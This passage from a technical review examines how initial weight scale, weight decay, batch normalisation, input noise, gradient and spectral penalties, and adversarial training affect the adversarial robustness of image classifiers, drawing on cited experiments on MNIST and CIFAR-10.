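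For this kind of network, Frei and colleagues proved the bound of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ when the data has $k$ clusters in balanced classes, and *Feature Averaging* proves a similar result. Frei and colleagues also proved that the network has good accuracy on new points even if it has far more parameters than training examples, so a test on clean data would not reveal the problem.

The theorem of Frei and colleagues describes the end of training at any initial scale, so small weights do not create this weakness, although they can bring a network to it sooner. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), which cites the work on early neuron alignment, raises the question of whether the same tendencies of training could instead favour robust networks. The four-cluster example suggests one way. If a neuron's output grew faster than in proportion to its input, for example as the square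 of the input, the clusters it was already most aligned with would have the most influence on how its weights changed. It would then tend to specialise in one cluster instead of averaging several.

Feature averaging is not a reason to prefer large initial weights. For inputs of length $\sqrt d$, the distance to the boundary is of order 1 under the lazy-training theorem and of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ under feature averaging. With $k = 100$ clusters in $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions, the second distance is about 10 times as large, ignoring constants. The two become comparable only when there are about as many clusters as dimensions, which is far more clusters than the theorem of Frei and colleagues covers.

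The three-layer experiment by Melamed and colleagues also showed no sign of a trade-off, as smaller first-layer weights greatly improved off-manifold robustness and left on-manifold robustness about the same. Feature averaging limits how much smaller initial weights can help, because the cluster centres lie within the data subspace and an attacker can perturb inputs in their directions at any initial scale.

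### Slow training from small weights

The main practical cost of small initial weights is slower training, especially in deep networks. He and colleagues proved a lower bound on the delay for deep linear networks with balanced layers. If the end-to-end weight vector starts with length $\varepsilon$, the time it needs to move by $\varepsilon/2$ is at least

$$C\,\varepsilon^{\,2/L-1},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ depends on $L$ and the data. The delay arises because the gradient for each layer contains the product of all the other layers. When every layer is small, that product is tiny and all the layers grow slowly.

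For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the power of $\varepsilon$ is 4.6 with three layers and 40 with ten. This overstates the effect of depth, because $C$ gets smaller as layers are added. If the weights already point in the right direction and the gradient of the loss with respect to the end-to-end weights has a constant length of 1, the equation for their growth gives the time to get from $\varepsilon$ to 1 as

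$$\frac{\varepsilon^{\,2/L-1}-1}{L-2}.$$

This is 3.6 units of time with three layers and 4.9 with ten, so at the same $\varepsilon$ the deeper network takes only about a third longer.

In practice, though, scaling every layer by the same factor changes $\varepsilon$ more in deeper networks. Dividing every layer by 3 divides $\varepsilon$ by $3^L$. Once the initial weights are small, it also multiplies the waiting time by $3^{L-2}$, which is 3 for three layers but 6,561 for ten. The final off-manifold weight is roughly $\varepsilon^{1/L}$, so it falls by only about a factor of 3 in both cases.

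Starting far from zero does not always avoid the delay, because weights that start with the wrong sign first shrink towards zero. In a ten-layer simulation by He and colleagues, such weights stayed near zero for about 60,000 iterations before moving towards the solution.

Most of the delay disappears if only the first layer starts small. Consider a deep linear network with one weight per layer, where the first weight starts at 0.01 and the others at 1. The gradient for the first weight contains the product of the others, which is 1, so that weight grows at full speed from the start. With the same constant gradient, the end-to-end weight reaches 1 in less than one unit of time at any depth. Applying this to ReLU networks is an extrapolation, but it suggests that shrinking only the first layer, as in the three-layer experiment, adds little training time.

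## Whether weight decay and other regularisation make networks more robust

Weight decay shrinks even the weights that the training data doesn't affect, so it should improve off-manifold robustness even when the initial weights are large. It does so on perfectly flat data, given enough training steps. In image classifiers, its measured effect is small, and far smaller than that of adversarial training.

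### How long weight decay takes to remove untrained weights

Melamed and colleagues add an L2 penalty on the first-layer weights to the loss of their two-layer network. The gradient for a weight vector then has two parts, a combination of training inputs from the data loss and $\lambda w_i$ from the penalty. The first part has no off-manifold component, so each step of size $\eta$ removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the untrained component and leaves its direction unchanged. After $T$ steps the untrained component is $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ times its initial value. From the standard initial scale, the upper bound on the off-manifold gradient becomes

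$$\|(I-P)\nabla N(x_0)\| \le (1-\eta\lambda)^T\sqrt{\frac{2a\ell}{d}},$$

which again fails with probability at most $e^{-\ell/16}$. Melamed and colleagues describe this as equivalent to starting from smaller weights and training without a penalty. That is exact only for the untrained component, because the penalty also acts on the on-manifold weights.

Their target is a factor of $1/\sqrt{2d}$, which brings the gradient below $1/\sqrt d$ however many neurons are active. For MNIST the factor is 0.025. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, a common choice for image classifiers, the time needed is

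$$T \approx \frac{\log(2d)}{2\eta\lambda} \approx 74{,}000 \text{ steps},$$

or about 157 passes through MNIST in batches of 128. After 10,000 steps, 61% of the untrained component is still there. The input dimension matters little, since ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions raise the time only to about 126,000 steps.

The optimiser matters more. Momentum of 0.9, a common setting, makes the steps about ten times as large and cuts the MNIST time to roughly 7,400 steps. With Adam, a penalty can act faster still. If a pixel is black in every training image, the only gradient on its weights comes from the penalty, and Adam rescales that gradient to a step of about $\eta$ almost regardless of $\lambda$. At a step size of 0.001, an initial weight of 0.036 gets close to zero within a few dozen steps. AdamW, a variant that applies the decay outside this rescaling, instead multiplies the weight by $1-\eta\lambda$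 at each step. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, it needs about 368,000 steps to reach the target.

Decay also stops the outputs from growing without limit, and smaller outputs alone would bring the boundary closer. In a logistic model with one weight and inputs of ±1, a decay of 0.0005 holds the output at about 5.8. Without decay, at the logarithmic rate with $c = 1$, the output would be 11.2 after 74,000 steps. But by then decay has reduced the off-manifold gradient 40-fold, so the boundary is still about 20 times as far away as it would be without decay.

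Melamed and colleagues tested the penalty only on data sets small enough to plot. For the seven points on a line and the 25 points on a flat grid through the origin, a penalty of strength 0.005 moved the decision boundary well away from the data. For the grid at height 0.5, they applied a penalty of 0.8 to the first layer alone and got a similar but weaker result. The five-layer network also behaved this way. Within each data set, they again trained every network to the same margin. They do not report the number of steps, so the plots are evidence of the effect's direction but not its rate.

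### Directions in which the data vary a little

Where the data vary, decay has to compete with the loss. Linear regression shows how this works. Along a principal direction in which the inputs have variance $v$, the squared-error loss pulls the weight towards its best value $w^*$ with strength $v$, and decay pulls it towards zero with strength $\lambda$. The two balance at

$$w = \frac{v}{v+\lambda}\,w^*.$$

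Weight decay therefore outweighs the data only in directions where the data's variance is below $\lambda$. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and $\lambda = 0.0005$, this means a standard deviation below 0.022.

Some of the weights that decay removes are ones that training fitted to noise. In the earlier regression example, an off-manifold weight settled at about $1/(\sigma\sqrt N)$ because of chance correlations in a sample of $N$ examples. For 10,000 examples, decay of 0.0005 changes that value as follows:

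| Standard deviation of the data, $\sigma$ | Final weight without decay | Share that decay leaves | Final weight with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 95% | 0.095 |
| 0.022 | 0.45 | 50% | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 17% | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

Without decay, the fitted weight grows without limit as the data get thinner, but with decay it never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt{\lambda N})$, which is 0.22 here. Decay also speeds up convergence in thin directions. At $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the gap to the final value halves in about 12,000 steps instead of 69,000.

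The same calculation suggests why ordinary decay does not make CIFAR-10 networks robust. Li and colleagues found that much of the gradient of such networks lay in the 301st to 800th principal directions, which account for 2.6% of the image variance. If each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25, the average variance in these directions is about 0.01, so a decay of 0.0005 would leave 95% of a learned weight. In the remaining 2,272 directions the average variance is about 0.0005, and the same decay would remove only half of the weight. A decay strong enough to suppress all of these weights would also suppress useful ones.

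The variance threshold is higher for the logistic loss because confident predictions flatten the loss. When the network gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the curvature is about a hundredth of the variance, so a weight decay of 0.0005 exceeds the curvature wherever the variance is below about 0.05. This calculation is exact only for a linear classifier near its solution.

### Tilted boundaries and the first experiments

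Tanay and Griffin had described the linear case in terms of tilt. An untilted boundary lies halfway between the average images of the two classes, perpendicular to the line joining them. If training puts weight on directions in which the data hardly vary, the boundary tilts towards the data while still separating the classes. A tilt of 80 degrees cuts the distance from each class average to the boundary to 17% of its untilted value.

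Strong weight decay removes the tilt. When all the weights are small, every output is close to zero and the logistic loss pulls equally on every example. For balanced classes with average images $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the weight vector then settles near

$$w = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{4\lambda}.$$

A direction in which the data barely vary, and which carries no information about the label, contributes almost nothing to this difference. If there are 10,000 examples and the averages are 2 apart on the manifold, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 makes them differ by only about 0.0002 in an off-manifold direction.

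Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, tested whether weight decay improves robustness using logistic regression that distinguishes 3s from 7s in MNIST. They attacked it by changing every pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction hurt the classification, which is the strongest attack of that L-infinity size on a linear model. They initialised some of the classifiers with the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 instead of random weights.

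| Training | Error on unaltered images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (earlier baseline) | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of averages, no training | 5.2% | 60% |
| Difference of averages, then L2 penalty of 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2 penalty of 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, L1 penalty of 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Training on attacked images | about 4% | 29% |

The model trained from a random start with a strong L2 penalty ends up almost as robust as the difference of averages, as the calculation predicts. The result for the penalty of 0.05 is weaker evidence that weight decay improves robustness, because nearly all of the improvement was present before training. The improvement also came with an error rate on unaltered images more than twice the baseline.

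Galloway and colleagues nevertheless preferred weight decay to adversarial training. They objected that adversarial training protects against one kind of attack and can expose a network to others. Changing about 20 well-chosen pixels defeated the adversarially trained classifier, while the one with the L2 penalty was reasonably robust to both attacks.

Weight decay helped much less on CIFAR-10. Galloway and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, without batch normalisation, for 250 epochs. A decay of 0.001 usually raised accuracy under PGD by 3 to 6 percentage points for perturbations below 16/255 per pixel, and by 6.8 points at most. The network without decay did better beyond 16/255, although accuracy was by then only about 15%. An adversarially trained network with far more parameters was more accurate until the perturbations reached about 40/255.

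*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) reports a similar experiment on MNIST, comparing high and low weight decay in LeNet, an early convolutional network. Fooling the network with high decay took larger L2 perturbations, and these looked more meaningful to people. The high-decay network also had a lower test error, at 1.2% against 1.6%, so on an easy data set some extra robustness can come without a loss of accuracy.

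### Why decay helped little in the cluster simulation

Haldar and colleagues repeated their simulation of clusters shifted off the manifold with a weight decay of 0.1, 200 times the usual 0.0005. They trained for 500 full-batch steps and checked that, without weight decay, the shorter training made no difference. Robustness improved slightly, but the networks remained about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks as before.

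If they kept the step size of 0.1 from the main simulation, each step multiplied the untrained weights by 0.99, leaving only 0.7% of their initial size after 500 steps. Weights that small can hardly be the main source of the remaining weakness. This agrees with their experiment on smaller initial weights and is stronger evidence, since here the random weights started at full size before shrinking.

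Decay would not have removed the learned weights. With $k$ equally large clusters whose shifts have length $s$ and are nearly orthogonal, the variance along the shift directions is about $s^2/k$. This exceeds 0.1 with fewer than 1,000 clusters if the shifts have length 10, but only with fewer than 10 clusters if they have length 1. Decay could therefore matter more for the shorter shifts, and a slight improvement would be as hard to explain as it was for smaller initial weights.

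### Weight decay in recent image networks

Recent work treats weight decay more as an influence on training than as a limit on what a network can learn. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) summarises several analyses in which weight decay mainly speeds up and stabilises training. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) studies sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Weight decay damped the oscillations of sharpness during training in convolutional networks, and it could lower the level at which sharpness settles in fully connected ones. Neither result directly concerns adversarial attacks.

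*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) studies local complexity, which measures how densely a ReLU network's linear regions are packed near the data. Local complexity fell late in training, around when adversarial robustness improved. In fully connected networks trained on part of MNIST, stronger weight decay made it fall earlier. The result is a correlation between weight decay and local complexity, so it links weight decay to robustness only indirectly.

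Zimmer and Karame (2025) tested the effect of weight decay directly on modern networks in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 18 levels of weight decay, then used two attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255 and do not use the network's gradients. One sends the network up to 500 queries and adjusts the image according to the outputs. The other, a transfer attack, designs the perturbation on other networks. The middle column below gives the share of an untrained weight that would remain after the full 200 epochs, calculated here from their step size, momentum, batch size and schedule.

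| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Untrained weight remaining | Accuracy under query attack | Accuracy under transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 88% | 97% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.00001 | 88% | 73% | 25% | 18% |
| 0.0001 | 94% | 4% | 32% | 1% |
| 0.0005 (default) | 95% | under 0.0001% | 28% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 93% | under 0.0001% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 79% | under 0.0001% | 16% | 11% |

Across this range, the untrained weights go from almost intact to negligible, but accuracy under the query attack shows no steady trend. At the default setting, decay should have removed any such weights long before training ends, yet the network is still easy to fool. Leftover first-layer weights are therefore a poor explanation for why these networks are easy to fool. This is expected from the argument about small filters, because a ResNet has hardly any weights that training cannot change.

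The query attack measures robustness only roughly, since 500 queries may miss a small perturbation that a gradient-based attack would find. Transfer attacks show the opposite trend, with the most robust networks at low weight decay. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to smoothness, because perturbations designed on other, typically smooth networks work best on a smooth target, and less decay makes the target less smooth. A network can therefore resist transferred perturbations even if its decision boundary is very close to its data.

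Zimmer and Karame conclude that stronger weight decay generally helps against query attacks. The trend is clearest when several networks, each trained on a different part of the data, decide together. With seven such networks, accuracy under the query attack rose from 34% at the lowest decay to 48% at 0.001. Clean accuracy also rose, from 74% to 88%, so the gain under attack may come from better classification in general.

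### What batch normalisation changes

Most modern convolutional networks, including ResNets, use batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch average from each neuron's input and divides the result by the batch standard deviation. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector by a constant therefore does not change the normalised input, so weight decay that shrinks the whole vector does not change the network's function. Weight decay still affects learning, because a gradient step changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

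Even so, decay can remove an untrained component. On flat data, the standard deviation depends only on the on-manifold part of the weight vector, $w_\parallel$. An off-manifold step $z$ changes the normalised input by

$$\frac{\hat w\cdot z}{\operatorname{sd}(w_\parallel\cdot x)},$$

so only the size of $\hat w$ relative to $w_\parallel$ matters. Rescaling $w_\parallel$ does not change the loss, so the loss gradient is perpendicular to $w_\parallel$, and each gradient step makes $w_\parallel$ slightly longer. Decay shortens both parts, but only $w_\parallel$ regains length from the data. The relative size of $\hat w$ therefore falls for as long as the gradient stays large enough. Once the gradient has almost vanished, both parts shrink at the same rate, and further decay no longer helps.

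Normalisation can also worsen an off-manifold weakness. Suppose two neurons respond equally to an off-manifold step, but the first varies by 1 over the training data and the second by 0.1. Normalisation multiplies the second neuron's input by 10 relative to the first, so its response to the off-manifold step becomes 10 times as large as the first's. Without normalisation, the second neuron would have little influence unless later layers learned to amplify it.

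*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) found that batch normalisation reduced accuracy under small perturbations and noise by double-digit percentages on five data sets. Replacing the normalisation with weight decay also removed the relationship between input dimension and vulnerability. Weight decay still had some effect in normalised networks, because the last layer usually has no normalisation and decay limits its outputs. These experiments did not separate off-manifold from on-manifold attacks, so the two-neuron mechanism is only a possible explanation.

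### Noise, gradient penalties and spectral penalties

Weight decay limits the weights and affects the response to the input only indirectly. Adding random noise to the training inputs acts on the response itself. In linear regression, noise with standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate changes the expected loss to

$$\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2+\tfrac12 s^2\|w\|^2,$$

which is the same as weight decay of strength $s^2$. Noise of 0.1 per pixel therefore equals a decay of 0.01. With $\eta = 0.1$, it would shrink untrained weights to the target of Melamed and colleagues in about 3,700 steps instead of 74,000.

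The noise has to be new at every step so that the model cannot fit it. The data that He and colleagues studied had a fixed noise value for each example, which a model can fit by chance. In the linear model, adding noise reduces accuracy as much as weight decay does. Noise of 0.1 halves a useful weight in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 0.1. Restricting the noise to off-manifold directions avoids this reduction on flat data, but requires knowing the manifold.

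Robustness to noise, like robustness to image corruption, does not guarantee robustness to attacks. A network that tolerates noise of 0.1 per pixel on MNIST may still fail after an adversarial step with a total length of 0.1.

An input-gradient penalty adds a multiple of $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ to the loss. For a linear model this is weight decay, but for a ReLU network it penalises only the sum of the weight vectors over the active neurons. The off-manifold parts of these vectors can cancel at the training points while each stays large, and a step that switches some neurons on or off can break the cancellation. The penalty therefore guarantees a small gradient at the data, but not a minimum distance to the decision boundary. It also makes each training step longer, because it requires differentiating the gradient. If the penalty applies to the gradient of the loss instead of the output, a network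 can partly satisfy it by becoming overconfident.

Spectral penalties limit the operator norm of each layer, which bounds how much a step of any length or direction can change the output. Of the three methods, only this one directly limits the network's behaviour away from the training points. But it does not target off-manifold weights. In the MNIST example with 1,000 neurons, the untrained part of the first layer stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 2.1. If the trained part stretches them by a factor of 10, a penalty on the largest factor mostly shrinks the trained part. Dividing the whole layer by its norm shrinks both parts by the same factor.

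The bound must also be judged relative to the size of the outputs, because rescaling them does not move the decision boundary. If the product of the norms is at most 1, the network can output +1 and −1 only for inputs at least 2 apart. With a tighter limit, the network must have smaller margins or misclassify some examples.

Srinivas and colleagues found that training with gradient penalties, training with noise and adversarial training could all make networks more robust off the manifold than on it. The gradients of such networks lie close to the manifold, so following them changes an image in the ways natural images vary. This explains why the gradients of robust networks often look meaningful to people, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. The gradients aligned best with the manifold at a moderate level of robustness. With excessive regularisation, the networks also became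 insensitive to changes along the manifold that matter for the label, and accuracy fell.

### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training input with an attacked version, usually one found by PGD. In a linear classifier, the worst L2 perturbation of length $\epsilon$ lowers the correctly signed output from $y\,w\cdot x$ to

$$y\,w\cdot x-\epsilon\|w\|.$$

The norm $\|w\|$ includes the off-manifold weights, so they now affect the loss and training shrinks them. Each step multiplies them by $1-\eta\epsilon p/\|w\|$, where $p$ is the average probability the classifier gives the wrong class under attack. For $\epsilon = 1$, $\|w\| = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, this acts like a weight decay of 0.1, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the off-manifold weights reach the 0.025 target in about 370 steps. Once the classifier is confidently correct under attack, $p$ is small and the weights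 shrink more slowly.

In Haldar and colleagues' geometric account, the attacked images can lie anywhere in a small ball around each original, and together these balls have as many dimensions as the input space. Adversarial training therefore closes the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space, which in their theory should prevent off-manifold attacks. They add that higher-dimensional data require more training examples, which would help to explain why adversarial training is difficult. If the argument implies complete protection, it is too strong, because the network is trained only on perturbations up to size $\epsilon$ and current networks often fail even within that limit.

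Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the adversarially trained baselines in *AdaGAT* (2025) classify about 52% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255. The method in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reaches 54.6%, with 85.9% on unaltered images. Networks trained in the ordinary way usually classify close to 0% correctly under attacks of this size but about 95% of unaltered images, so adversarial training raises accuracy under attack by some 50 points and lowers it on unaltered images by about 9. It also takes several times as much computation, because each PGD step needs its own gradient calculation.

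Weight decay has a clear but smaller effect within adversarial training. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested values from 0 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and found that 0.0005 worked best. Without weight decay, accuracy under attack fell by 5.06 percentage points, about a tenth of the gain from adversarial training itself.

The benefit of weight decay in adversarial training probably has little to do with untrained weights, because the attacked images already train the network in off-manifold directions. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) uses decay to counter robust overfitting, in which a network gets better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting them on new images. Too much decay, however, prevents the network from fitting the attacked images at all. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity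 of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), adversarial training failed completely at a decay of 0.01.

The same experiments showed that adversarially trained networks have larger weights than ordinary ones, even under strong decay, possibly because networks with small weights cannot fit the attacked images. The total size of the weights is therefore a poor guide to robustness, although large weights in untrained directions remain harmful.

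Zimmer and Karame compared adversarial training with tuning weight decay, step size, momentum and batch size together. For a single network, the best settings they found gave 30% accuracy under the query attack and 51% under the transfer attack. Adversarial training gave 68% and 69%, and its clean accuracy was only one percentage point lower.
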